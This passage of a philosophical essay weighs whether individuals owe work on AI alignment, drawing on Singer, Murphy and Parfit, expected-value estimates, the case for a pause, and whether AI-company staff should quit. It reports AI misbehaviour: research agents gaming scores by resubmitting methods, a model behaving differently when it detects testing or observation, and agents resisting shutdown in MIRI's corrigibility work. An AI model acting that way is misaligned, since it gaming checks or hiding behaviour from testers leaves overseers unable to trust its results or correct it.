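Singer replies that the conclusion follows from the premises, so if it conflicts with ordinary standards, those standards may be wrong. Henry Sidgwick and J. O. Urmson had given a practical reason for the ordinary standards, which is that people will stop following a moral code altogether if it is too demanding. Singer doubts this, because what people find possible depends heavily on what others around them do and expect. He adds that the worry applies only to what we should require of others, not to what we ourselves ought to do. Ines might therefore hold herself to a standard that she couldn't fairly use to blame a colleague.

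The objection also applies much more strongly to some people than to others. Alignment research is a severe sacrifice for a father of three who would have to move abroad, retrain and live on a grant. It is hardly a sacrifice for a graduate who finds the subject fascinating and has a well-paid offer in the city where she lives, so she can't use the demandingness of morality to excuse not replying to the offer.

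In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), Liam Murphy objects that principles like Singer's require people who comply to do more and more as fewer others comply. He has no general objection to high demands, and he thinks philosophers who complain about them are objecting to the wrong thing. As *Give Till It Hurts?* explains, he would not let a principle of beneficence require more of a person than it would if everyone complied, so nobody would have to do more than a fair share because others do less.

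The two views can require very different amounts of work. Suppose alignment takes 50,000 person-years and a million people could contribute. If they all did, each would owe 0.05 of a year, or about 18 days. If only 1,000 come forward and they have to do everything, each owes 50 years. Murphy would let Ines stop after 18 days. Singer considers a similar argument, that a person need give only £5 because £5 from everyone would be enough. He replies that a person would owe no more than £5 if everyone gave that much, but not everyone does.

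Murphy's condition does not quite imply the 18 days, because a million people doing 18 days of research each would produce very little. A sensible plan under full compliance would have specialists work for years while everyone else funded them. In his thesis, *Fair Morality*, Murphy recognises that people with unusual abilities can face higher demands even when everyone complies, although he counts this as a further source of unfairness. So someone with a rare talent for alignment might owe a large part of her career as her fair share.

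The blog post *Fair shares and others' responsibilities* (2008) makes the most damaging objection. If Ines should not suffer because other people fail in their duty, the people who still need help shouldn't either, and they have far more to lose. Suppose two children are drowning in the pond and two adults are beside it. One adult walks off, and the other wades in and saves a child. She has now done her half, but very few people would let her go home while the second child drowns, which the compliance condition seems to permit. Singer's principle isn't obviously unfair either, since it applies the same rule to both adults. The complaint of unfairness is even odder with AI, because Ines and the people who didn't help would all die together if alignment failed.

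Murphy's view is more convincing about blame. When the second child drowns, most of the blame belongs to the man who walked off. Similarly, people who did nothing about AI have little standing to criticise Ines for working only 40 hours a week. But having done her fair share is a poor reason for her to stop when another easy step would do a lot of good. The fair-share limit also applies only to duties to help, so it doesn't excuse anyone who is adding to the danger.

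Schroeder proposes a different way to keep the latitude that most people think they have, which is to assign imperfect duties to groups and not to individuals. Humanity, or everyone able to help, would then be strictly bound to deal with the risk, while each member kept some choice about her part. This fits the need claim well, because it explains how "someone must solve alignment" can express a real duty without assigning it to a particular person. But the group would still have to decide who does what, and at present nobody has the authority to decide for it.

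### Whether one person's effect is too small to count

Ines might accept all of this and still say that one more person makes no difference to a problem this size. The chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics" in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) is mostly about such excuses.

The right way to measure a person's contribution is to compare what happens if she acts with what happens if she doesn't. It is a mistake to use her share of the total instead. Suppose flood water has trapped a hundred miners, and it takes four people standing on a platform to raise the lift that will save them. Five people are available, and one of them could go elsewhere and save ten other lives on her own. If all five join in, her share is 20 lives, but the other four would have saved the miners without her, so she should go elsewhere. Now suppose only four people are available, and one of them could save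 fifty people elsewhere. His share of the hundred miners is only 25, but if he leaves, all hundred die, so he should stay.

How much Ines contributes by taking a job in AI safety depends on what would happen without her. If the institute would otherwise hire someone nearly as good, she contributes little more than the difference between her work and that person's. But if a small team can't run its experiment without her particular skill, she may be responsible for the whole result.

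Another mistake is to ignore very small chances when the stakes are very large. In an invented example, if 1,000 researchers together raised humanity's chance of survival from 80% to 85%, each would add 1 in 20,000 on average. Earlier researchers probably took the most promising work, so the next person might add half that, or 1 in 40,000. With 8 billion people alive, this comes to 200,000 expected lives.

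If the benefit grows with the square root of the number of researchers, the next person adds half the average. If it grows with the logarithm, the next person adds only about a seventh of the average, which is 1 in 138,000, or 58,000 expected lives. Either way, the expected number of lives saved is far more than the roughly 2,000 a surgeon would save at one a week for 40 years.

If numbers anywhere near these are right, Ines has a very strong reason to contribute, but it doesn't follow that she must solve alignment. Her career raises the chance of survival from 85% to 85.0025%, which means it has a 1 in 40,000 chance of changing the outcome. If her duty were to make the difference, she would almost certainly fail however well she worked. The calculation also doesn't specify how much work would be enough. Nor does she have to do the research herself, because if she can raise the money for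 two other researchers as good as she is, she contributes twice as much.

The calculation also assumes that safety work only reduces risk. Researchers developed training on human ratings partly as a safety method, and it also made chatbots useful enough to sell. *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* quotes a speaker who worried that efforts to raise awareness of the risk had ended up accelerating AI, and that effective altruists had given the possibility little serious thought. If Ines's work also speeds up capabilities and so raises the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, her net contribution falls to 120,000 expected lives. If it raises the chance by 1 in 25,000, she does more harm than good in expectation.

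| Invented assumption about the next researcher | Change in the chance of survival | Expected lives |
|---|---|---|
| Adds half the average | +1 in 40,000 | +200,000 |
| Adds a seventh of the average | +1 in 138,000 | +58,000 |
| Adds half, but speeds up capabilities a little | +1 in 67,000 | +120,000 |
| Adds half, but speeds up capabilities more | −1 in 67,000 | −120,000 |

Even a small speedup in AI development could make Ines's net effect harmful. If each month of lost preparation time lowers the chance of survival by 0.1 percentage points, she cancels out her whole contribution by bringing dangerous systems forward by 18 hours. Subtracting the harm from the benefit may even be too lenient, because the duty not to harm is stricter than the duty to help.

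### What sceptics say about tiny probabilities

Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, argued against ignoring very tiny chances, in reply to essays by Frank Miller and Rolf Sartorius and by Allen Buchanan, which held that people should ignore them. If people should ignore such chances, nobody would have reason to vote for the sake of the result. Parfit used an estimate that one vote has a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding a close American presidential election. With 200 million Americans, voting is worthwhile if the better candidate would benefit the average citizen by more than half the burden of voting. He also asked whether a nuclear engineer could ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. If a reactor has many parts, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, and every engineer ignores chances of that size, there will be a catastrophe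 fairly soon.

Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls this idea discounting and notes that it solves several stubborn problems, which is why it survives. For example, any drive to work might kill someone, so a theory that absolutely forbids killing innocent people seems to forbid driving to work unless drivers may ignore sufficiently small chances.

It doesn't help Ines much, however. About 1,600 people die on the roads of Great Britain each year out of some 66 million, or roughly 1 in 40,000, and few people think it irrational to wear a seat belt. A threshold high enough to excuse her would also excuse a lot of careless driving. It would excuse all 1,000 researchers too, so each could decline to help because her own chance of making a difference was negligible, and together they would lower the chance of survival by 5 percentage points. Parfit's remedy is to consider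 the combined effect of a set of acts as well as the effect of each one.

Parfit extends the point to effects that nobody could notice. In his example, a thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart for a thousand thirsty men in the desert, so each donor gives each man a thousandth of a pint. He concludes that they all ought to pour, even if no man could detect any single contribution. Shrader-Frechette (1987) accepts that people should not ignore such effects but finds Parfit's three main arguments highly questionable. The case for alignment research can do without those arguments, because people would notice extinction. It needs only the claim that small chances matter, which Parfit thought was the easier case because a tiny chance is still a chance, while a tiny benefit might not be a benefit.

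A better complaint is that nobody knows the chance that one person's work would prevent a catastrophe. People can estimate the effect of a vote from past elections, but there are no past alignment problems to count. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* offers an estimate in microdooms, each a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. Its model starts with 350 people in the field and assumes that an ideal workforce of 100,000 would cut the risk by 20 percentage points. With diminishing returns, one more career averts 49 microdooms, about twice the invented figure for Ines. But the post calls its own models "extremely naive and simple", and the result depends on guesses. If the ideal workforce would cut the risk by only 2 points, a career averts about 5 microdooms. No version of the model allows for a career that increases the risk. Such estimates are good enough to show that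 being one of many is no excuse, but far too weak to establish that a particular person must leave her job.

### What expertise adds

Whether expertise obliges a person to help depends on who else is present. When a passenger collapses on a train and the guard asks for a doctor, a dermatologist on holiday has a duty to help that the accountant beside her lacks. Nobody hired her to look after the passengers, so her duty comes from being able to help when others can't. If a cardiologist gets there first, the dermatologist no longer has to help.

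People generally agree that someone with the right skills should help in a brief emergency, but they disagree about needs that don't end. Some regions have almost no doctors and people die there every week, yet few would say that a dermatologist must move to one of them for the rest of her working life. Singer would say that she must, unless she is doing something comparable where she is. Most other people think that she is obliged to help with a rescue that takes an hour, but that devoting her career to a need is admirable rather than required. Alignment research seems more like devoting a career than like a short rescue. A specialist is probably obliged to do shorter tasks, such as answering a regulator's question honestly, reviewing a safety paper in her own area, and telling colleagues if she finds a dangerous flaw. Whether she is obliged to spend the next ten years on alignment depends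 on whether one accepts something close to the strong version of Singer's principle.

A person with no aptitude for alignment research has no duty to do it, and may have a duty not to take up researchers' time. If an experienced researcher can supervise five juniors, a sixth who will never be able to work alone takes supervision away from the other five. This is especially hard on conscientious people, who tend to hear "this is the most important problem" as "you must become an alignment researcher". They can still do a great deal in other ways. Suppose a researcher costs $150,000 a year and, on the invented numbers, saves 200,000 expected lives over a 20-year career, or 10,000 a year. Someone who gives $5,000 a year toward that cost then accounts for about 330 of those lives each year. They could also run an institute's payroll or look after a researcher's children.

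### Whether the field still needs another person

Parfit qualifies the water-cart case by noting that once the cart is full, another pint only makes it overflow, so a person who knows this has no reason to pour. Similarly, whether a person has reason to work on alignment depends partly on how many people already do.

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimates that there are about 600 full-time-equivalent technical researchers. He added up the staff of organisations he could identify, and said he had never come across some others that a reader listed. *Safety Research & Resources*, a compiled reference page, says the 600 work at 68 organisations that explicitly call themselves AI safety organisations, and puts growth at 21% a year, which would make it about 730 in 2026. The page also cites an estimate by 80,000 Hours that several thousand people work on major AI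 risks if big companies and universities are included. The true number of technical researchers is probably somewhere between the two. If the benefit grows with the logarithm of headcount, the next person adds a fifth as much to a field of 3,000 as to a field of 600. That is a big reduction, but on any of these counts the field is still far from having all the people it could use.

The number of people may soon matter less, because AI systems have begun to do some of the work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner built automated researchers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten known failures to fix in small models that anyone can download. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), compliance with jailbreaks and power seeking.

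Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature and its colleagues' results, proposed a training method, trained the target model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and received a score on three to five public benchmarks. The score was a geometric mean, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. The evaluator also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following. The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model, and they never saw the benchmark used for the final check. The top method beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark for all ten failures, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

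For comparison, 28 human researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. They had worked on technical safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the study team then implemented. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. On three of the seven, no human idea improved every benchmark without reducing the model's capabilities. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a human $150. Starting from a human idea did not improve or worsen the agents' results.

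Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that Claude closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, while six human researchers closed 20% on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The humans had one attempt and never saw a score, while Claude's figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it. Anthropic puts Claude's advantage over the best human proposal at 20%. Chen and colleagues also detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. None of the 39 became a reported result.

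The agents also relied on earlier human work. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used a single published technique, and when the team removed the literature review from one run, the agents closed 21% of the gap instead of 29%. People had built and chosen the benchmarks too. The study doesn't test whether the improvements survive long further training, and it can't cover failures that nobody can yet measure. Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that the greater danger is in work that humans find hard to judge. Even without sabotage, the agents could produce a convincing case that the next model is safe, containing an error that neither they nor the people checking it can see.

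Ines is in the position of the fifth person at the platform in Parfit's mine example, whose help is not needed there. If she planned to spend three years learning to train sycophancy out of small models, she would save more lives elsewhere, because AI agents can already do much of that work for a few dollars an hour. But a person who can devise a test for a failure that has no benchmark, or find the mistake in a safety argument that everyone else accepts, may be more valuable than before, because agents will produce far more methods and arguments than anyone has time to check. This work is harder than what Ines had planned to do, and fewer people will be able to do it.

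## Whether calling for a pause meets the obligation

Few people can do the work that Ines would now have to do, and many who worry about AI campaign for a pause instead. Critics say these campaigners are leaving the real problem to others, because a pause doesn't align anything and somebody must still find a method that works before it ends. Campaigners reply that alignment researchers who don't seek a pause are working on something nobody can finish before companies build the systems that need it. robo (2024) makes this case bluntly in *robo's Shortform*, arguing that from 2013 to 2023, people who feared AI tried to stop others from building dangerous systems by researching how to build AI, and thought it gauche to ask governments for a ban. According to robo, they had nothing ready when the public turned out to be fairly open to regulation.

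The levee example shows how both sides can be partly right. The town was 400 sandbags short at midnight. Suppose one of Maria's neighbours fills no bags but spends the evening on the phone persuading the operator of an upstream dam to hold the water back for six hours. If the 60 people on the levee keep working, they need to fill about seven more bags each, and the town stays dry. The neighbour has then done more than any of them. But if everyone goes to bed because of the call, the river floods the town at six in the morning instead of midnight.

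Calling for a pause can satisfy the contribution claim, which requires only that a person help reduce the risk. Neither a call for a pause nor a career in research can satisfy the outcome claim. Whether calling for a pause reduces the risk depends on how hard alignment is, how likely a pause is, how much time it would provide, and what people would do with that time.

### When each side is right

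Suppose that in three years companies will build AI systems capable of taking over. If alignment needs two more years of research at the present rate, the researchers will finish in time anyway, and a campaigner who could have joined them has probably chosen the less useful job. If it needs five years, research alone will not be enough. Even if recruiting sped up the work by a third, it would still take three and three-quarter years, but a two-year pause would give researchers just enough time. If it needs 30 years, a two-year pause would be too short, and only an open-ended prohibition would help.

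A two-year pause also adds two years of research only if the research can continue at full speed. If half of it depends on studying models more capable than any that exist, the pause may add only one year, and the five-year problem stays unsolved.

Researchers disagree about which of these cases is the real one. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Christiano's doubts about the available fixes support the opposite view. Zvi Mowshowitz is pessimistic for a reason that more alignment research wouldn't remove. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, he argues that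 the companies could solve alignment and still lose everything because their plans for the resulting systems are so bad.

In *Seth Herd's Shortform*, Seth Herd once drew a simple rule from this disagreement. If alignment is very hard, people must shut AI development down or probably die, and if it is less hard, they should mostly work on alignment. A reader replied that the difficulty of alignment isn't enough to decide between the two. Someone who thinks doom is likely may still expect governments to make it likelier, while someone who thinks it fairly unlikely may still want governments to end the race to reduce the risk further. The reader is right, because the value of campaigning depends on how much difference a pause would make, and a high risk doesn't guarantee a large difference.

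In November 2026, Rodriguez said in *It's still up to us in 2027* that the world could pass a point of no return within 12 to 18 months. If so, people who still have to train as researchers will be too late unless somebody else wins them time. A campaign that needs ten years to change public opinion will also be too late.

The chance of a pause is harder to judge. AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* lists competition at home and abroad, the profit motive, and opposition from President Trump as obstacles. However, the physical side of stopping AI development is unusually manageable. 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* points out that only a few thousand people have the expertise to pursue superintelligence. They need tens of billions of dollars' worth of machines, which come from a handful of factories and sit in enormous buildings at known locations. A government could stop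 development if it made this its top priority. No government has done so, and persuading one to is a job for campaigners.

### The exchange between Herd and cousin_it

Herd and cousin_it made the most direct attempt to compare the two kinds of work in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (28 November 2026). They asked where people who want to reduce AI risk should put their money and effort. They exchanged statements privately and revised them until both were willing to stop. They had used the same method in an earlier debate, but this time each persuaded the other on many points. They published the final pair of statements, so readers see their positions after they had moved closer together.

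Barlark's *Two Authors Debated Alignment Versus Slowdown and Then Agreed on Several Points* (2026), a tongue-in-cheek summary written by an AI model, gives the main arguments. cousin_it argues that people undervalue activism and should move some money towards it at the margin. In cousin_it's view, AI companies move faster than the rest of society, so society needs them to slow down. cousin_it cites Ralph Nader, who helped make cars safer without ever working on car technology.

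Nader met an obligation without doing any engineering. But when he published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in 1965, engineers had already invented the seat belt, and no law made manufacturers fit it. Alignment doesn't yet have an equivalent safeguard. A campaigner can get companies to adopt existing precautions and to wait for new ones, but somebody else still has to invent the new ones.

In the exchange, Herd argues that the answer depends on the project, and that broad arguments for alignment or for slowing down don't settle it. This is looser than his earlier rule. He built some simple mathematical models, with a spreadsheet where readers can enter their own estimates. His top priority would be to find out whether today's alignment results predict anything about superhuman systems, which he thinks people now guess at mostly by feel. This seems right, because finding this out would show which of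 the cases above is closest to the truth, and so whether the next person should do research or campaign.

The exchange also considers whether some alignment work is harmful because it hides evidence of the problem. Suppose a safety team trains a model to stop telling lies that users can catch, but leaves the lies they can't. The public sees a well-behaved product, and politicians lose interest. If the team had refused, the model would have embarrassed the company and frightened people into acting. On this reasoning, a team might withhold such work until the last moment so that people see the failures and act. The exchange compares this to playing chicken with the headlights out, since nobody knows when the last moment is. People hurt by the failures in the meantime would also have a fair complaint against anyone who could have prevented the harm.

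A few people oppose the research for a different reason. The computer scientist Stephen Casper told his host in Shapira's *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE* that he supports a pause and would also like to halt research on making superintelligent systems pursue their creators' goals. He worries less about rogue AI than about a handful of companies having obedient AI while the public loses its power. Asking Casper why he isn't solving alignment makes little sense, because he thinks a solution would make things worse.

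Herd and cousin_it recommended frantic work on both alignment and slowing down, along with better models for choosing between them. *Should you increase AI alignment funding, or increase AI regulation?* reaches much the same answer, that the two goals hardly conflict and the community can pursue both. That answer is for a community, but a person with 40 working hours a week usually has to pick one. If informed people can argue for weeks and still not rank the two options, nobody can accuse her of neglecting her duty just because of which one she picked. She may reasonably choose based on what she is good at and can keep doing for years.

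### Why a pause looks harder than it is

People who compare alignment research with a pause often judge them by different standards. A research plan can leave its hardest step for later. A team may plan to train a model to help with alignment, then check the model's work with a method that hasn't been developed yet, and colleagues will call the agenda promising. But when someone proposes a pause, readers immediately ask how it would get through the current Congress, with the current president, and what China would do, because a treaty has to go through existing governments, whose faults are well known.

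The research plan looks more practical than it is because its obstacles are harder to see than those facing a pause. If the plan depends on three unsolved steps and each has a 40% chance of working out, it has about a 6% chance of success. A pause with a 10% chance of getting through the legislatures would be more likely to succeed. In AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, complained that people meet huge challenges in technical alignment with enthusiasm for huge efforts, but dismiss slowing AI with barely any thought.

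The bias can run the other way among people who know more about machine learning than about government. Someone who has watched several alignment methods fail may underestimate how hard a treaty is to achieve, imagining that it mostly requires enough politicians to understand the danger. Governments have understood the danger of climate change for decades without cutting emissions enough to stop it.

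### How MIRI gave up on solving it

MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, has itself tried to solve alignment. After dropping its early plan to build a safe AI, it spent years on the mathematics of how a very capable agent would reason and what could make it safe. In a 2015 project, its researchers tried to specify an agent that would let its operators switch it off and would not try to cause or prevent the pressing of its shutdown button. An agent that scores points for making paper clips will resist being switched off, because it can't make clips afterwards. If it gets enough points for shutting down to make up for that, it may try to frighten its operators into pressing the button. The researchers examined several ways of balancing the two rewards and found a flaw in each.

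In 2017 the institute began a new set of research directions, which it mostly kept private. At the end of 2020 it announced that these had made limited progress and that its leaders were looking for something better, which they didn't find. In January 2024 the institute set new priorities, with policy first, public communication second and research last. It gave two main reasons. It thought alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time, so that only an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI offered much hope. The events of 2023 had also shown that politicians and the public were more willing to listen than it had expected. Later that year it said it aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier development worldwide. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for the general public.

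Herd was at first baffled by MIRI's campaign for a halt, because by his account its leaders put the chance of doom at around 99% and knew the campaign would probably fail. He came to see it as the least doomed strategy given what they believe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity has a 1% chance of surviving if AI companies carry on and a 50% chance if the world halts. A campaign that makes a halt one percentage point more likely then adds 0.49 points to the chance of survival. A research programme would have to raise the 1% to about 1.5% to add as much, which is a lot to ask of people whose best ideas have failed. For someone who thinks survival is 75% likely without a halt and 85% likely with one, the same campaign adds only 0.1 points, and research may easily add more.

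MIRI's choice makes sense on its own estimates. Whether others should follow depends on those estimates, and Herd notes that almost everyone else who has thought seriously about the risk puts it lower, including people such as Christiano who have worked on it for a long time. MIRI's failure is mainly evidence about the approach it tried, which was to get the theory right before building anything. Researchers who experiment on real models have different tools. According to Transformer, Jan Leike, who leads a team at Anthropic, argues that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as the models improve. Yudkowsky doubts there will be time for enough steps.

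The case does answer the charge that people call for a pause because they can't be bothered with the hard work of solving alignment. MIRI's members had worked on it for longer than almost anyone. If a surgeon spends years treating a disease caused by a polluted river, then leaves to campaign against the factory upstream, her patients may miss her, but it would be odd to say she had stopped caring about the disease.

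### Whether campaigners must bring a solution

In ordinary life, people accept that someone can demand a halt to something dangerous without knowing how to fix it. A tenant who smells gas may demand that the landlord turn off the boiler, and the landlord can't refuse on the ground that the tenant doesn't know how to repair it. Opponents of a pause sometimes say that nobody should call for one without offering a solution to alignment. This rule makes even less sense for AI, because campaigners could call for a pause only once they had a solution, when the main reason for pausing would be gone.

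Many of them go further and put the burden of proof on the builder. Brad Littlejohn's *Society Is Not Software* argues this from a conservative tradition going back to Edmund Burke. He reasons that breaking a thing is much easier than putting it back together, so the person who wants to change it has to show that the change is safe. Littlejohn describes a government adviser who wanted to let AI spread, see what went wrong and then pass laws to fix each problem. He thinks this treats society as software, where a developer can release a faulty version one day and patch it the next. Zvi also puts the burden on the builders, writing that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" to carry on.

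The AI companies haven't met this burden. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi argues that they don't have an acceptable plan even for what happens after they build superintelligence. Most of their leaders know that people don't want to hand control to AI systems, but they have nothing better to offer and hope to find something with the systems' help. If lacking a plan disqualifies people who call for a pause, it should disqualify the companies first.

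But the argument has limits. A burden of proof is a rule for what to do while the answer is unknown, and it can be set too high for anyone to meet. No one can prove that a new system will never cause a catastrophe. The burden also applies to some of the remedies. A worldwide ban would need inspectors in data centres, limits on who may buy chips and a way of punishing states that cheat. No government has run anything quite like it, so a consistent Burkean would also ask what harm those new powers might do.

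The burden of proof could sensibly work as it does for new drugs. A company that wants to sell a drug must show that the drug is safe and effective, and regulators don't ask critics to invent a better one. But regulators tell the company what kind of trial would satisfy them. Similarly, people who want a pause needn't know how to solve alignment, but they should be able to say what the pause is for and what evidence would end it. Otherwise an AI company has no way to meet the burden, and legislators can't tell a pause from a permanent ban.

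*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, distinguishes between progress in making new levels of capability safe, the ability to judge how risky a given step is, and the ability to restrain development when safety requires it. A pause is an exercise of restraint, and people can use it to improve all three. Christiano thinks the world should probably slow down now until it has the security, governance and risk management to slow down sharply later, when it matters most. On this view, an early pause has a purpose even if solving alignment takes far longer than the pause lasts.

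The second of Carlsmith's abilities urgently needs work. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that when safety researchers tested OpenAI's Astra model, it recognized about half the time that it was being tested. When told that people were reading its written reasoning, it wrote much less of it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Until testing improves, a developer could have a perfectly safe model and be unable to show it.

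A pause with a fixed term, like the six months in the 2023 letter, is easy to check but may run out with nothing achieved. The open-ended condition in the *Statement on Superintelligence* avoids that problem but leaves people to argue over which scientists have to agree. A narrower condition might work better. For example, outsiders could secretly train dangerous habits into ten models, and the pause would continue until an AI company's methods identified at least nine of those models without flagging any of ten clean ones. This wouldn't prove that the next model was safe, but both sides could see whether the company had passed.

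### The case that a pause would backfire

Someone who campaigns for a pause contributes nothing if she makes the danger worse, so arguments that a pause would backfire are relevant to whether she has met her obligation.

One of them dates from 2023, when the first pause letter was in the news. According to this argument, public pressure makes companies work on what the public can see. Voters and journalists can see whether a chatbot says something offensive and whether its maker has published a document about safety. They can't see whether the model deceives its supervisors in ways that leave no trace. Suppose a company has 20 people working on safety, and bad publicity leads it to move eight of them to work that will look good in a newspaper. The company then appears to care more about safety but has only 12 people left on the dangerous part. On this view, people with influence should persuade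 the companies privately. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* contains a similar defence of what Americans call secret congress, the idea that the two parties can make deals on things everyone agrees about as long as nobody publicises them.

Some of what happened in 2026 fits this argument. *Making AI safer is not impossible*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that when the heads of the leading companies called for a slowdown in September, some observers saw a marketing ploy. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said that companies that want to slow down can do so without anyone's approval, and that their appeals to government were requests for protection from competition. But Anthropic and OpenAI also promised that month to let outside evaluators work inside the companies, which is more than private persuasion had achieved in years. A company can also pretend to take safety seriously much more easily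 than it can pretend not to be running a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city. The argument is a good reason for campaigners to ask for things that outsiders can check.

Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, doesn't think that getting the public involved is very dangerous. She says that some people treat the public as a wild god that it would be reckless to wake, with no way of knowing what it will do.

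Other opponents think a pause would harm alignment research. Nora Belrose, who worked on interpretability at the research group EleutherAI, argued in September 2023 that alignment depends on feedback from real models, and that researchers who can't build new ones will drift back into untested theory. She also warned of an overhang. If chips keep improving while nobody may use them for large training runs, capabilities could jump suddenly when the pause ends, leaving less time to react than gradual progress would have allowed. Both points are stronger objections to a long pause that ends all at once than to one that allows research on existing models and lifts its limits in stages.

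ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that a US slowdown is less likely to give China the lead than many people expect. Chinese companies are about six or seven months behind, but they save a great deal of effort by learning from American models. Without those models, they would be 13 or 14 months behind. If American companies slow down, Chinese companies will have less to learn from. Limits on computing power would still shrink the US lead, though probably not eliminate it.

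Scott Alexander objects that some steps towards a global pause can damage plans that do without one, which would be needed if the campaign failed. Zvi agrees in general but thinks this is often false of the particular actions Alexander criticises. A campaigner can at least avoid demands that make sense only if she is certain to win.

The most sweeping objection is that a pause might never end. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI progress comes only from better chips and growing investment. Investment is responsible for the rapid progress of recent years, and it depends on momentum. If a pause breaks that momentum, investors will be scared off and money will be hard to raise again, leaving only the slow improvement of chips. A pause would therefore probably cause a long AI winter, and humanity might never build superintelligence. wolajacy considers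 that worse than a moderate risk of extinction, and writes "if no one builds it, everyone dies," reversing the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

One can take the slogan literally by counting only people alive now and assuming that superintelligence would end death from disease and old age. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. On those assumptions, a year's delay is worth it only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Those deaths would be a serious loss, but the required reduction is modest for people who put the risk at 10% or more and expect a pause to help much. If future generations count too, the required reduction is far smaller.

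A bigger worry is that a pause could become permanent. Suppose a pause would cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 10%, and never building superintelligence would be as bad as extinction. The chance of a good outcome is then 80% without a pause, and 90% multiplied by the chance that development resumes with one. The pause is therefore worth it if the chance that it lasts forever is below about 11%. If a world without superintelligence is half as good as one with it, the limit rises to 25%. For someone who thinks a pause would only lower the risk from 5% to 3%, and who agrees with wolajacy about how bad it would be never to build superintelligence, the limit is 2%.

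Grace had answered this worry three weeks before wolajacy's essay appeared. She thinks the risk of not starting again for an extremely long time is low, because forever is a long time and people are unlikely to forget something so valuable. She compares the worriers to a man on fire who won't let anyone put him out in case he can never get warm again. To her, they seem to assume that people today are much more capable of acting than people will be later, and so they accept huge sacrifices to have the decision made now. She adds that the stakes of regulating AI too much are tiny compared with those of regulating it too little, and that even badly designed rules will very often just slow things down by accident.

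wolajacy's mechanism doesn't require anyone to forget, however, only investors to stay away. History offers him some support. American regulators authorised no new nuclear reactors between 1978 and 2012, although nobody had forgotten how useful electricity was. But other countries kept building them, and the United States did start again. AI has also been through two winters, in the 1970s and from the late 1980s, and investors came back after both. Better chips would make it easier for them to return. If the price of computation halves every two and a half years, a training run that costs $10 billion today will cost about $625 million in ten years, which a single rich company could pay for without any momentum at all.

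The falling price makes a permanent halt unlikely and a long one hard to enforce, since each year more companies and governments could afford to break it. Campaigners therefore have more reason to worry that a pause will collapse before anyone has used the time than that it will last forever.

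## Whether employees of AI companies should quit

An engineer at a frontier company can agree with everything a pause campaigner says. Both have to decide how much help they owe, but the engineer also has to decide whether she adds to the danger by doing her job.

The duty to help can conflict with the duty not to contribute to harm. Suppose a safety researcher tests her company's next model for dangerous behaviour. If she stays, the company fixes two of the faults she finds and releases the model in March. If she leaves, nobody else can run the tests, and the company releases the model in June with the faults still in it. Her duty to help is a reason to stay, but her duty not to contribute to harm may be a reason to leave, because her work brings the release forward and the world may need the extra three months more than it needs the fixes.

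People who tell an employee to quit an AI company usually say she is helping to build something terrible. Those who want her to stay often answer that the company would build it without her, perhaps with less care.

### George the chemist

Bernard Williams tested that answer in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973) with the case of George, an unemployed chemist with a doctorate, small children and poor health. An older chemist offers him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The older man isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the research will go on whatever George decides. He wants George partly because, if George refuses, the job will go to another young chemist who has no scruples and will probably pursue the research more zealously.

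If only outcomes count, George should obviously accept the job, since his family will be better off and the weapons will come more slowly. Williams doubted that this was the right answer. Judging only by outcomes makes George as responsible for what the other chemist would do as for what he does himself, a doctrine Williams called negative responsibility. Williams also thought that George's opposition to these weapons was one of the commitments around which he had built his life, and not just a preference to weigh against other people's. Requiring George to drop that commitment whenever doing so would lead to a better outcome was, for Williams, an attack on his integrity, in a sense closer to wholeness than to honesty.

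George has a better excuse than most AI employees, because he would slow the weapons work down by being less keen on it than his rival. An engineer who joins a frontier company and trains models as fast as she can may repeat the older chemist's argument that someone else would take the job anyway, but she doesn't slow the work down.

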